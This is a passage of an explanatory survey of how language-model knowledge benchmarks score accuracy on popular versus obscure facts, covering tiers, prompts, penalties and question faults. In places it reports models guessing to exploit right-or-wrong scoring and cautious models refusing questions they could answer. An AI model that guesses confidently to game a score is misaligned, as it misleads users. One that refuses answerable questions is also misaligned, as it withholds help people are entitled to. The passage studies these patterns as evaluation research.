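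To check ChatGPT's judging, Sun and colleagues marked 840 randomly chosen answers by hand and agreed with it on 98 per cent, disagreeing on about 17. That is good enough to trust the broad pattern, but errors matter more in the tail. If they all went in one direction, they would shift accuracy by about two points, which is a twentieth of GPT-4's head score but more than a tenth of its tail score. The 98 per cent covers all tiers and models together, so the judge could be less reliable for obscure entities. It may also overstate the judge's reliability if the sample included "unsure" replies, which are easy to mark. The 16 models declined about 39 per cent of questions on average, and excluding that share of the sample would lower agreement to about 97 per cent if the 17 disagreements remained.

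Jackson and colleagues compared several judges with human graders and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed most closely with the humans. Artificial Analysis uses GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge for version 1.1. This change of judge is another reason to be careful when comparing scores over time.

### How the prompt changes the scores

The wording of the instructions affects how often a model answers, and therefore every measure. The Head-to-Tail prompt tells the model to use as few words as possible and allows "unsure" as an answer. It includes two sample questions, one about the capital of China and one about the capital of an invented country, and the sample answer to the second is "unsure".

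These instructions make answers more stable. Sun and colleagues asked ChatGPT 1,200 questions twice, and without the instructions it gave a different answer the second time to 18 per cent of them. This fell to 4 per cent when they asked for brief answers, and to 1 per cent when they also allowed "unsure" as an answer and included the examples.

Giving ChatGPT the option to answer "unsure" also cut its hallucination rate by 13 percentage points. This result comes from only 150 hand-marked questions, so the margin of error is at least five points either way, but the option clearly had some effect.

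A small change to the examples also had a large effect. One version of the prompt replaced the question about China with a question made from the same template as the test question, along with its answer. For example, a model would see who wrote one book before being asked who wrote another. With this prompt, ChatGPT gave more correct answers in every tier, and also more wrong ones.

| ChatGPT, 2023 | Accuracy, standard prompt | Accuracy, matched example | Hallucination rate, standard prompt | Hallucination rate, matched example |
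|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 29.4% | 38.3% | 17.2% | 24.7% |
| Torso | 21.9% | 29.8% | 14.6% | 22.8% |
| Tail | 9.5% | 15.4% | 10.5% | 20.2% |

Sun and colleagues suspect that the matched example made ChatGPT more confident, so it answered questions it would otherwise have declined. For tail entities, accuracy rose by 5.9 points and the hallucination rate by 9.7, so about 38 per cent of the additional answers were correct, compared with 54 per cent for head entities. ChatGPT could evidently answer some of the questions to which it had replied "unsure". But the example may also have helped it guess by showing what kind of answer to expect, so the extra correct answers may not all be evidence of stored facts.

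They also told GPT-4 to give its best guess instead of saying "unsure" on questions about the most popular tenth of head entities in film. Its accuracy rose from 63.5 to 68.8 per cent and its hallucination rate from 13.5 to 16.7 per cent, so most of the additional answers were correct.

Other changes made little difference. Removing the two sample questions changed ChatGPT's accuracy by less than a point in every tier, as did rewriting the film questions as sentences with a blank at the end. The tiers stayed in the same order under every prompt, but the size of the gap between head and tail varied. ChatGPT's head accuracy was 3.1 times its tail accuracy with the standard prompt and 2.5 times with the matched example.

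### Whether a wrong answer should cost points

If accuracy is the only score, a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is one reason models still make things up. Suppose a model's best guess has probability *q* of being correct. If a correct answer scores one point and everything else scores zero, guessing scores *q* points on average and "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing is better whenever there is any chance of being right. Developers who tune a model to do well on such tests will therefore teach it to guess when it doesn't know the answer.

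Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its scale might still rank "I don't know" below a decent answer that contains made-up facts. They conclude that a few specialised hallucination tests won't change how developers train models as long as the main tests reward guessing.

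Guessing can also distort a comparison of tiers, because a model leaves more questions unanswered in the tail. Suppose GPT-4 had guessed every time it said "unsure" on Head-to-Tail, and one guess in ten had been right. Its accuracy would have risen by 3.6 points in the head, to 43.9 per cent, and by 6.5 points in the tail, to 25.5 per cent. Its tail accuracy would have been a third higher with no gain in knowledge, and its hallucination rate in the tail would have risen from 15.9 to 74.5 per cent. Real guesses are probably right less often in the tail than in the head, which would reduce this distortion.

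The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A guess is then worth

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points on average, which is above zero only if *q* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 50 per cent gives a penalty of one point, as in the Omniscience Index, and a threshold of 90 per cent gives a penalty of nine. (They list a penalty of two for 75 per cent, but their formula gives three.)

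The size of the penalty can reverse the order of the tiers. With a penalty of one point, GPT-4 scores 17.0 in the head and 3.1 in the tail. With a penalty of three, it scores −29.6 in the head, −25.7 in the torso and −28.7 in the tail, so the head becomes its worst tier. GPT-4 wasn't told about the penalty and might have declined more questions if it had been, so this isn't a fair test of it. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold in the instructions for this reason. Without it, a model can't adjust how often it declines to suit the penalty, and a developer has to choose between doing well under a mild penalty and doing well under a harsh one.

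There is also a good case for not penalizing wrong answers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity to estimate the sizes of models whose developers keep them secret, on the reasoning that a model needs a certain number of parameters, or weights, to store a given number of facts. Each tier's score is the share of questions answered correctly. A penalty would require choosing its size and whether to raise negative tier scores to zero. Li found that these choices hardly affected the overall relationship between score and size, but did change the estimates for individual models.

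GPT-4's results on Head-to-Tail show why the second decision matters. With a penalty of two points, its scores would be −6.3 on the head, −6.0 on the torso and −12.8 on the tail. Raising all three to zero would make the tiers look equal, even though GPT-4 answered twice as many head questions correctly as tail questions.

Scoring without a penalty works best when guesses rarely succeed, so Li designed many of the questions to be hard to guess. Some ask for the exact year an institution was founded, which could be any of about 500. Others ask for a computer scientist's field of research. The field alone would be easy to guess, so the model must also name a real paper, system, employer or co-author. Refusals are harder to deal with, because Li warns that models trained to be very cautious can refuse questions they could have answered, amounting to tens of percentage points. Li therefore treats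 the estimates for these models as lower bounds.

The two positions are compatible because they concern different uses of a score. A penalty makes sense when the aim is to find or train a reliable model. Counting correct answers is better for finding out which facts a model can produce, provided that the prompt encourages every model to answer and the questions are hard to guess.

### Combining the tiers into one score

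Head-to-Tail has the same number of head, torso and tail questions, and its overall score weights the three tiers equally. GPT-4 scored 40.3 per cent on the head, 33.4 on the torso and 19.0 on the tail, for an average of 30.9. Other weights would give a different overall score, as the 80/15/5 mix did for the invented model A. On the DBpedia questions, about half the benchmark, GPT-4 scored 47.6 per cent on the head, 36.5 on the torso and 27.3 on the tail.

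| What the average counts | Weight of head | Weight of torso | Weight of tail | GPT-4's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every tier equally | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 37.1% |
| Every entity equally | 1.3% | 15.8% | 82.9% | 29.0% |
| An invented mix of users' questions | 80% | 15% | 5% | 44.9% |

The second row estimates how GPT-4 would do on an entity picked at random from DBpedia's eight million. Because nearly all of those are in the tail, the average is close to the tail score. The effect is larger for films, where 99 per cent of titles and people are in the tail, and GPT-4's average would drop from 41.7 to 11.3 per cent.

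The equally weighted average of the tiers approximates GPT-4's accuracy on entities picked in proportion to their popularity, because each tier holds about a third of the total popularity. An entity with twice as many recorded facts would be twice as likely to be picked. The approximation is rough because Sun and colleagues drew entities at random within each tier, without favouring the more popular ones. If accuracy also rises with popularity inside a tier, the equal average will be slightly too low. In the head, GPT-4 correctly answered 46 per cent of the questions about the most popular tenth, compared with 40.3 per cent for the whole tier, which suggests that accuracy does rise with popularity there.

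The third row is the relevant one for a company that wants to know how often its users will get a correct answer. But Sun and colleagues note that the developers of the main language models and search engines don't release their users' queries, so the right weights for that row are not publicly known.

Weights also can't correct for how the questions were chosen. The DBpedia questions give every relation about the same weight, however rare it is. A question about a relation can only concern an entity for which the database records that relation, so a tail entity with two recorded facts has few chances of being picked. The tail questions therefore probably lean toward better-documented tail entities, and 29.0 per cent may be too high an estimate for DBpedia as a whole. The estimate doesn't cover entities outside the database.

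The overall score also depends on the mix of subjects. DBpedia supplies about half the questions, so it has about half the weight in GPT-4's overall score of 30.9 per cent. Weighting DBpedia, films, books and academic research equally would lower that score to 27.5 per cent.

### Sampling error

Even a well-chosen sample of questions gives slightly different results from another sample of the same kind. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* independent questions correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

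√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

and the 95 per cent margin of error is about twice that. Head-to-Tail has 6,057 questions per tier in total and about 1,000 per tier in each of its specialist subjects. At GPT-4's overall accuracy, the margins are:

| Questions per tier | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,057 | ±1.2 points | ±1.2 points | ±1.0 point |
| 1,000 | ±3.0 points | ±2.9 points | ±2.4 points |

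GPT-4's overall gap of 21.3 points between head and tail has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so chance cannot explain it. With 1,000 questions per tier, a gap of less than about four points could easily be due to chance. For books, GPT-4 scored 1.5 points higher in the torso than in the head, which is no evidence that it knew more about less popular books. Li's benchmark began with only 200 questions per tier, which gives a margin of error of up to seven points.

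Accuracy when attempted has a wider margin of error because it leaves out the missing replies. GPT-4 attempted about 2,100 of the tail questions, so its tail accuracy of 54.4 per cent has a margin of 2.1 points either way. The nine-point difference between head and tail is much larger than chance would explain, but the half-point difference between head and torso could be due to chance.

The formula treats questions as independent, although many share a template. If GPT-4 is bad at one type of question, it will get many of them wrong. This has little effect on comparisons between tiers, because every tier uses the same templates, but it is a serious problem for generalising to other relations, because the 3,000 questions about books cover only four relations.

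Repeating the same questions does not measure this kind of error. Jackson and colleagues ran some models ten times and found that the Omniscience Index had a standard deviation below 0.005, presumably on a scale from −1 to 1, which would be half a point on the published scale. They use this to justify scoring each model on a single run. The result shows that the models answer consistently, but a different set of 6,000 questions could still move the index by more than 0.005.

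## Closed-book tests: accuracy in each tier

All 16 language models that Sun and colleagues tested in 2023 were most accurate on the head entities in the Head-to-Tail benchmark, less accurate on the torso and least accurate on the tail. Flan-T5 3B, a small model from Google, had the lowest scores, with 3.9 per cent correct in the head and 1.3 per cent in the tail. GPT-4 had the highest, with 40.3 and 19.0 per cent. The benchmark assigns entities to tiers by popularity alone, so its method did not guarantee that accuracy would fall from head to tail.

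Accuracy varied by subject as well as by tier. The table compares GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B, a Meta model with downloadable weights.

| Accuracy (%) | GPT-4 head | GPT-4 torso | GPT-4 tail | Llama 2 head | Llama 2 torso | Llama 2 tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 59.3 | 55.0 | 10.9 | 39.2 | 33.9 | 10.7 |
| Books | 22.8 | 24.3 | 16.9 | 15.0 | 12.9 | 3.1 |
| Academic research | 15.8 | 10.5 | 3.9 | 12.9 | 11.1 | 5.3 |
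| DBpedia | 47.6 | 36.5 | 27.3 | 9.9 | 6.9 | 5.7 |

GPT-4's film score barely drops from head to torso, then falls sharply in the tail. Even the torso titles are among the few thousand most popular on IMDb, while the tail includes a vast number that hardly anyone has rated. The book tiers are much closer together in popularity, and GPT-4's score on books drops only six points from head to tail.

GPT-4 and Llama 2 correctly answered about the same share of questions on obscure films, but GPT-4 declined 74 per cent of the questions and Llama 2 declined 44 per cent. When they did answer, GPT-4 was right 43 per cent of the time and Llama 2 was right 19 per cent of the time. GPT-4 may well have stored more facts about obscure films and declined some questions it could have answered.

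### Why the head of one subject can be harder than the torso of another

GPT-4 correctly answered 55.0 per cent of torso questions about films but only 15.8 per cent of head questions about academic research. Sun and colleagues attribute the low academic scores to the subject's low popularity. Because each subject has its own tiers, a journal article can be in the head with a readership that would put a film deep in the tail.

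Refusals account for much of the gap. GPT-4 declined 74 per cent of the academic head questions and 28 per cent of the film torso questions. It was right on 61 per cent of the academic questions it answered and 76 per cent of the film questions it answered, so excluding refusals narrows the gap from 39 points to 15.

The types of question also differ between subjects. A film question may ask for a release year, whereas an academic one may ask where somebody received a PhD. Sun and colleagues tested how much this mattered by recalculating the scores without the types of question that users are unlikely to ask. GPT-4's accuracy on books rose from 21.3 to 39.1 per cent, so unusual questions had lowered it considerably. Its accuracy on academic research rose only from 10.0 to 11.2 per cent, so low popularity is the likelier cause of the low score there.

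Citation counts may also be a poor guide to what is in models' training data. In Incompressible Knowledge Probes, Li asked 140 models about 345 computer scientists and found a rank correlation of 0.575 between a researcher's citation count and the share of models that recognised them. Even researchers with more than 10,000 citations were recognised by only about six models in ten. Only 18 per cent of the models recognised the database researcher Dan Suciu, who has about 24,000 citations, while 69 per cent recognised Psaras, who has 318 citations and is associated with the widely used file-sharing system IPFS.

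Li's explanation is that tutorials, blogs and software documentation spread the names of popular tools and their creators much further than academic papers do. The evidence comes mainly from a closer look at 20 researchers, and some of their citation counts turned out to belong to other people with the same name. Still, the explanation is consistent with GPT-4's difficulty with head entities in the academic domain.

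### What success and failure in each tier indicate

GPT-4 correctly answered only 46 per cent of the most popular tenth of head questions. Its accuracy varied widely by subject, with 63.5 per cent for films and 25.3 per cent for academic research. Obscurity alone is unlikely to explain the errors on films, although a few of the "popular" people in that group rank highly because of a famous film they worked on.

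Some questions about head entities ask for facts that are rarely stated. Li compared questions about the names of institutions and places with questions about the years they were founded or opened. For entities with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models got 73 per cent of the names right and 47 per cent of the years. For entities with articles in five or fewer, the figures were 30 and 26 per cent. The head group had only 39 questions, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

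Nearly every model learns the most repeated facts, so a correct answer about a head entity is weak evidence of wider knowledge. A failure on a question about a head entity often points to a rarely stated fact, a refusal or a bad question.

A correct answer is more informative in the tail because, if it is hard to guess, the model has probably learned the fact from only a few mentions. Most models can be expected to fail there, so a failure alone does little to distinguish a good model from a bad one. The middle tiers are often the most useful for comparing models. When Li ranked models with downloadable weights by their accuracy in the third of the benchmark's seven tiers, the order nearly matched their ranking by overall accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.965.

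### Why wrong answers rose for some models and fell for others

Llama 2's hallucination rate on Head-to-Tail rose towards the tail, whereas GPT-4's fell. The missing rates show how this happened.

| Model | Hallucination rate, head | Hallucination rate, tail | Missing rate, head | Missing rate, tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 23.3% | 15.9% | 36.3% | 65.1% |
| ChatGPT | 17.2% | 10.5% | 53.3% | 80.1% |
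| Llama 2 70B | 30.3% | 38.6% | 53.5% | 55.4% |
| LLaMA 13B | 77.2% | 91.9% | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Vicuna 13B | 55.0% | 70.0% | 31.0% | 25.3% |
| Falcon 40B | 36.4% | 46.6% | 47.4% | 48.5% |
| Falcon-Instruct 40B | 30.5% | 34.8% | 52.7% | 60.9% |

GPT-4 gave fewer wrong answers in the tail because it declined far more questions there. Llama 2 declined a little over half the questions in every tier, and on the DBpedia questions it declined between 67 and 68 per cent in each. Because it gave fewer correct answers in the tail but declined about as often, its wrong answers increased.

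Sun and colleagues suggest that models differ in how well they estimate their own confidence. A model that can detect when it lacks an answer will decline more questions about tail entities. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, two kinds of further training that shape how a model responds, may explain the difference.

Their own results offer mixed support. Vicuna 13B, a version of LLaMA 13B fine-tuned on conversations with a chatbot, declined 28 per cent of all questions, compared with LLaMA's 1 per cent. But it had not learned when to say "unsure", since it declined more in the head than in the tail. Falcon-Instruct 40B did better. Its missing rate was higher than that of Falcon 40B, the model it was made from, by 5 points in the head and 12 points in the tail.

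A falling hallucination rate also doesn't mean that a model is knowledgeable. The rate fell for GPT-4 and ChatGPT, but also for RWKV 7B and both sizes of Flan-T5, which had the lowest overall accuracy of the 16 models.

A more direct test would make each model answer the questions it had declined, then compare those forced answers with the ones it had volunteered. If a model mostly declines questions it would get wrong, the forced answers should be right much less often. Sun and colleagues did something close to this by telling GPT-4 to guess on the most popular film questions. About 62 per cent of the extra answers were right, compared with 82 per cent of its original answers. GPT-4 therefore tended to decline questions it was more likely to get wrong, but it also declined many that it could have answered correctly. Repeating the test in every tier, and with Llama 2, would show whether Llama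 2 is also more likely to decline questions it would get wrong.

Researchers could also ask the model to state its confidence in each answer. If a model is well calibrated, 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence should be right, in the tail as well as in the head. If Llama 2 were well calibrated in the head but overconfident in the tail, that would support the explanation.

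### Seven tiers and newer models

Head-to-Tail's published results stop at GPT-4 and Llama 2. Incompressible Knowledge Probes gives results for 201 models, including several from the first half of 2026, on seven tiers labelled T1 to T7. One T1 question asks for the capital of Norway, a T5 question for the year the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded, and a T7 question for the country where Tadekho Hill lies (Canada).

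GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions, nearly all for the easier tiers. About 82 per cent of its drafts ended up in T1 or T2, no matter how obscure Li told it to be. Li concludes that a model cannot write questions about facts it does not know. For harder questions, Li drew 557 facts from Wikidata, mainly about institutions and places, and 345 researchers from DBLP and OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. The remaining 97 questions were mostly written by hand.

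Li looked for T7 candidates among researchers with 10 to 50 citations and for T5 candidates among those with 500 to 5,000. But a question's final tier depends on how six reference models answer it, and the median researcher in T7 has 325 citations. Researchers in T7 are therefore less obscure than the range of 10 to 50 suggests.

The table shows accuracy for some of the strongest models, with two older ones for comparison.

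| Accuracy (%) | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | T5 | T6 | T7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 95 | 67 | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 94 | 91 | 60 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 100 | 99 | 95 | 82 | 58 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with reasoning | 100 | 99 | 97 | 96 | 84 | 46 | 18 |
| Grok 4 | 100 | 99 | 97 | 94 | 88 | 41 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99 | 100 | 94 | 81 | 41 | 13 | 5 |
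| GPT-4 | 99 | 99 | 97 | 82 | 67 | 26 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97 | 96 | 51 | 26 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The first three tiers no longer separate the leading models, and even GPT-4 answers nearly every question in them correctly. The large gains since GPT-4 are on more obscure facts. GPT-5.5 scores 28 points higher than GPT-4 in T5 and 41 points higher in T6, but it still fails to answer four out of five T7 questions correctly.

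Claude Opus 4.8 scores well below GPT-4 in T5 even though it is much newer. It gave wrong answers to only 4 per cent of those questions and declined to answer more than half. Li attributes the falling scores of recent Opus models largely to such refusals. Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy in T5 rose from 25 per cent to 71 per cent when it reasoned before answering, although its stored facts were the same.

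GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 have the same accuracy in T7, but GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to 72 per cent of the questions and Fable to 20 per cent. Of the questions each model answered, Fable got about half right and GPT-5.5 little more than a fifth. There was a similar contrast between GPT-4 and Llama 2 in 2023.

GPT-4's hallucination rate fell towards the tail on Head-to-Tail, but on Li's questions it rises from 1 per cent in T1 to 25 per cent in T6, then dips to 22 per cent in T7. This is probably because GPT-4 answers almost every T1 question correctly, which leaves hardly any room for wrong answers, whereas it failed on about 60 per cent of the head questions in Head-to-Tail. Whether hallucinations rise or fall towards the tail therefore depends partly on how hard the easiest tier is.

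### How much of the decline is built in

Li's six reference models range from Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a very small model from Alibaba, to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The weakest model that answers a question correctly determines its tier, so a question belongs to T3 if the third model answers it correctly and the second does not. T7 contains the questions that all six get wrong. Li dropped about 15 per cent of candidate questions because a weaker model got them right and a stronger one got them wrong.

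This procedure guarantees that each reference model's accuracy falls sharply from the tier it defines, where it should get everything right, to the next, where it should get everything wrong. The published scores come close to that.

| Reference model | Tier it defines | Accuracy in that tier | Accuracy in the next tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | T1 | 94% | 15% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | T2 | 97% | 31% |
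| Qwen 3 32B | T3 | 87% | 29% |
| Qwen 3 235B | T4 | 72% | 19% |
| Kimi K2.5 | T5 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | T6 | 94% | 11% |

Both Qwen 3 models and Kimi ran with reasoning on, which may be one reason their scores don't fit the pattern exactly. Li leaves Gemini 3.1 Pro out of the main comparison of frontier models because its T6 score is inflated.

The decline in other models' accuracy does show that many of the same facts are hard for different models. If each model knew an independent random half of the facts, Li's procedure would still produce seven tiers, and each reference model would still fall from 100 per cent to zero at its own boundary. But any other model would score about 50 per cent in every tier. GPT-5.5, which is not a reference model, instead drops from 95 per cent in T5 to 20 per cent in T7.

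Li sorted these facts by difficulty, so the decline in accuracy cannot show that they are hard because they are obscure. Citation counts provide separate evidence that difficulty and obscurity are moderately correlated. The median count falls from 6,859 in T3 to 325 in T7, and the rank correlation between tier and citations is −0.51. Head-to-Tail assigns tiers by popularity alone, so its decline does show that accuracy is lower for less popular entities.

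Dropping questions that break the expected order also makes models look more alike than they are, because a small model can know something that a larger one does not. Li regards the dropped questions as ambiguous, and some surely are. The choice of reference models may also affect the tiers. Five of the six come from Chinese companies, so facts common in Chinese text could end up in easier tiers than they would with other models. The founding year of Hunan Normal University is in T3, the same tier as the date of the Battle of Hastings.

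In *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions in the benchmark's first version as ambiguous or wrong, mainly in the harder tiers. They also found that Li's code raised negative tier scores to zero, contrary to the description in Li's paper. Li replied that the criticism was fair, and that AI agents had produced the paper, code and questions in about four days without outside review.

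The revised version, which supplies the figures above, leaves out 89 questions and no longer deducts points for wrong answers. In the first version, nearly every model scored close to zero on T7 because these penalties cancelled out the points for correct answers. Without them, the median T7 score is about 8 per cent and the highest is 28 per cent. Li still doesn't treat T7 as a clean measure of knowledge, because some correct answers are probably lucky guesses and nine of the questions are too easy for the tier.

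### What a single total can hide

Some of the best-known factuality tests give each model one overall score. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions hard enough that OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude got fewer than half right. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona et al., 2025) cut this to 1,000 questions, most of them about niche facts. It removed questions with conflicting sources and near-duplicates, including most of the 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. It balanced the rest by topic and answer type, but did not sort them by popularity.

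The main score on SimpleQA Verified is an F1 that has nothing to do with word overlap. It is the harmonic mean of accuracy and accuracy when attempted. With *A* and *H* as fractions, this simplifies to

F1 = 2*A* / (1 + *A* + *H*).

Gemini 2.5 Pro led the original results with 55.6 per cent, but the choice of questions affected that figure. When several questions shared a source, Haas and colleagues preferred one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. Finally, they removed questions that all the leading models could answer, which alone lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 58.4 to 55.6. Such filtering keeps a test difficult but removes many of the questions that would show whether a model is reliable on well-known facts.

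Another filter removed about 800 questions because their sources included websites that restrict AI companies' use of their content. Haas and colleagues note that some niche facts appear on very few sites. The remaining questions may therefore over-represent obscure facts that were more likely to appear in models' training data.

For the closed-book part of *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) started with topics that many users ask about and picked the least frequent of them. They then kept questions that were difficult for a group of open models and whose answers appear in Wikipedia. The leaderboard gives one accuracy figure per model for all 2,104 questions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4 per cent, GPT-5 55.8 and Claude 4.5 Opus 30.6.

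On Li's questions, GPT-5 and Claude are within three points of each other in each tier from T1 to T4, but GPT-5 leads by 8 points in T5 and 15 in T6. Without tiers, it is hard to tell where a gap like this comes from.

Total accuracy can also rise while accuracy in the tail barely changes. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 47.1 per cent on Li's benchmark, up from 40.4 for Claude 3 Haiku. More than four fifths of that gain comes from T3 and T4, while accuracy in T6 and T7 stays at 1 or 2 per cent. Both models declined to answer most questions in those two tiers, so the scores there cannot show whether the newer model had learned more of the obscure facts.

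Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.7, both with reasoning, have almost the same average accuracy across the seven tiers, at 69.3 and 69.8 per cent. Claude is 18 points better in T4, and Grok is 14 points better in T7. But Grok gave wrong answers to 78 per cent of the T7 questions, compared with 16 per cent for Claude, so some of its lead in that tier may come from guessing.

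## Checks on the questions: guessable answers, shared names and wrong reference answers

A gap between head and tail scores can come from the questions as well as from the model. Easily guessed answers raise tail scores and make the gap look too small, while ambiguous names lower tail scores and make it look too large. Wrong reference answers can distort the gap in either direction. PopQA, the benchmark from *When Not to Trust Language Models*, is a good place to check for these problems because its very short questions give little more than a name.

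### Popularity and accuracy on PopQA

PopQA's 16 relations include a person's occupation, a film's director and a country's capital. It has no fixed tiers, so Mallen and colleagues calculated, for each relation, the correlation between the logarithm of an entity's Wikipedia page views and a model's score (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one).

The correlation between popularity and accuracy was roughly 0.4 for davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that answered about 35 per cent of the questions correctly, and about 0.1 for GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small open model. Squaring 0.4 gives 0.16, so popularity accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in GPT-3's results. The rest includes real differences between facts about equally popular entities, lucky guesses and faults in the questions.

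The correlation between popularity and accuracy was positive for almost every relation, but its size varied. Larger models did poorly on occupations, authors and directors, and their accuracy on these depended strongly on popularity. They did better on countries and sports, where popularity mattered less. For countries, it made no visible difference to any model. Taken at face value, the country result would mean that models know where obscure places are as well as they know where famous ones are.

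### Answers a model can guess

Mallen and colleagues suggest that the models were often guessing. A model that has never read about a village with a Polish name can guess that it is in Poland and will usually be right. For other relations, a few answers are so common that a model can guess with little help from the name. For example, "red" will be right fairly often when a question asks for the colour of something unfamiliar.

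In EntityQuestions, many questions about the capitals of the least popular places contain the answer. For example, the capital of the canton of Marseille-Belsunce is Marseille. Models therefore did well on both the most obscure and the most famous places and worse on those in between, so the correlation between popularity and accuracy can be positive or negative depending on which entities are in the sample.

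Guessing helps most in the tail, where a model has more gaps to fill. Suppose it knows a share *K* of the answers and guesses the rest, and a share *g* of its guesses are right. Its accuracy is then

*A* = *K* + (1 − *K*) × *g*.

If a model knows 60 per cent of the head answers and 10 per cent of the tail answers, and guesses the rest with 30 per cent success, it scores 72 per cent on the head and 37 per cent on the tail. Guessing shrinks the gap from 50 points to 35 and makes the model appear to know about half as much about tail entities as about head entities, when it knows a sixth as much.

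The same formula can remove the effect of guessing if *g* is known:

*K* = (*A* − *g*) / (1 − *g*).

GPT-3 correctly answered 19 per cent of PopQA's 4,000 least popular questions. If it guessed whenever it didn't know the answer, and one guess in ten was right, it knew only 10 per cent of the answers, and nearly half of its correct answers were lucky guesses. Removing lucky guesses at the same rate would lower its overall score by a much smaller proportion, from 35 to 28 per cent. The one-in-ten rate is invented for illustration, and the real rate must vary widely between relations.

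### Names shared with something more famous

One question in Head-to-Tail asks who wrote the "Choke" published in 1996. The reference answer is Stuart Woods, but GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, whose much better-known novel of the same title came out in 2001. Sun and colleagues give this as an example of an error but don't explain it. Whether or not GPT-4 had learned about Woods's book, its training data probably contained far more about Palahniuk's.

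*Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (2021) cites evidence that language models link an ambiguous name to a particular entity based on their training text, which usually favors the famous one. If a question asked only who wrote "Choke", a model would probably answer "Palahniuk". That would be correct if the question was about the head entity and wrong if it was about the tail entity, so the same ambiguity can raise the head score and lower the tail score.

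Ambiguous names are more of a problem in PopQA than in Head-to-Tail because PopQA adds no details to names. When asked "In what country is Pierre?", GPT-3 answered France, but the question was about the capital of South Dakota. "What genre is Unknown?" refers to a fantasy magazine from around 1940, but GPT-3 replied that "Unknown" was not a specific genre of music.

PopQA's sampling method probably made such questions more common. To avoid a set made up almost entirely of obscure entities, Mallen and colleagues favoured those whose names appeared often in a sample of web text. But they counted every appearance of a name, whatever it referred to, so each ordinary use of the word "unknown" made the magazine more likely to be selected. An entity whose name never appeared in the sample could not be selected. PopQA's less popular entities therefore probably have more ambiguous names than obscure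 entities in general.

The usual remedy for a shared name is to add a detail, as Sun and colleagues did with the year for "Choke". For Incompressible Knowledge Probes, Li found that about 12 per cent of the Wikidata questions in the three hardest tiers had ambiguous names. For example, "In what year was Putnam founded?" could be about a town in Connecticut or a county in Florida. Li added a region, year or similar detail to the questions, always from a Wikidata field other than the one containing the answer.

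About 30 per cent of the candidates for the hardest tier, T7, then turned out easy enough for T5. Some had evidently seemed obscure only because they were ambiguous. But a detail can also make the answer easier to guess. Knowing that a town is in Connecticut, for example, rules out most of the centuries in which it could have been founded.

A name-collision filter removes entities with ambiguous names. Li excluded researchers with certain kinds of common name, such as two-character Chinese names, and later dropped 59 more who shared their exact name with another researcher who had at least 100 citations. Li also replaced 16 names, all in T7, the hardest tier, because their database profiles belonged to chemists, virologists and others rather than computer scientists. Li's tiers depend on which models can answer a question, so unanswerable questions collect in the hardest tier, which doesn't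 happen when tiers are based on popularity.

Filtering by name also makes the remaining sample less representative. After adjusting for citation counts, Li found that models recognised researchers with common East Asian names 22.6 per cent of the time and those with uniquely spelled names 44.6 per cent of the time. Other differences between the groups may explain part of this gap, but a test that leaves out common names will probably overstate models' accuracy on obscure researchers in general.

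### Wrong, incomplete and outdated reference answers

A clear question is still a bad test if its reference answer is wrong. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (2025) gives examples from WebQSP, an older question set whose answers come from a database. The reference answer to where Andy Murray started playing tennis is "2005", and the reference answer to who is president of Peru "now" is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016.

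Incomplete reference answers can also cause correct answers to be marked wrong. PopQA accepts every answer that Wikidata lists, but Wikidata can omit some. For the producer of *The Faculty*, the reference answer is Robert Rodriguez. GPT-3, given a retrieved passage, named his co-producer, Elizabeth Avellan, and got no credit. Such omissions are probably more common for obscure entities, because fewer people edit their entries.

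The best evidence on whether errors vary with popularity comes from DBpedia. In *Utility-Oriented Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation with Limited Annotations*, Marchesin, Silvello and Alonso (2024) had at least three crowdworkers check each fact in a sample from the database. *Scaling Trust* (Irrera, Marchesin and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for seven groups of facts, ranked by how often they came up in queries to DBpedia.

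| Popularity group | Share of facts that were correct |
|---|---|
| 1 (least popular) | 83% ± 2 |
| 2 | 85% ± 2 |
| 3 | 85% ± 2 |
| 4 | 89% ± 2 |
| 5 | 89% ± 2 |
| 6 | 90% ± 3 |
| 7 (most popular) | 87% ± 3 |

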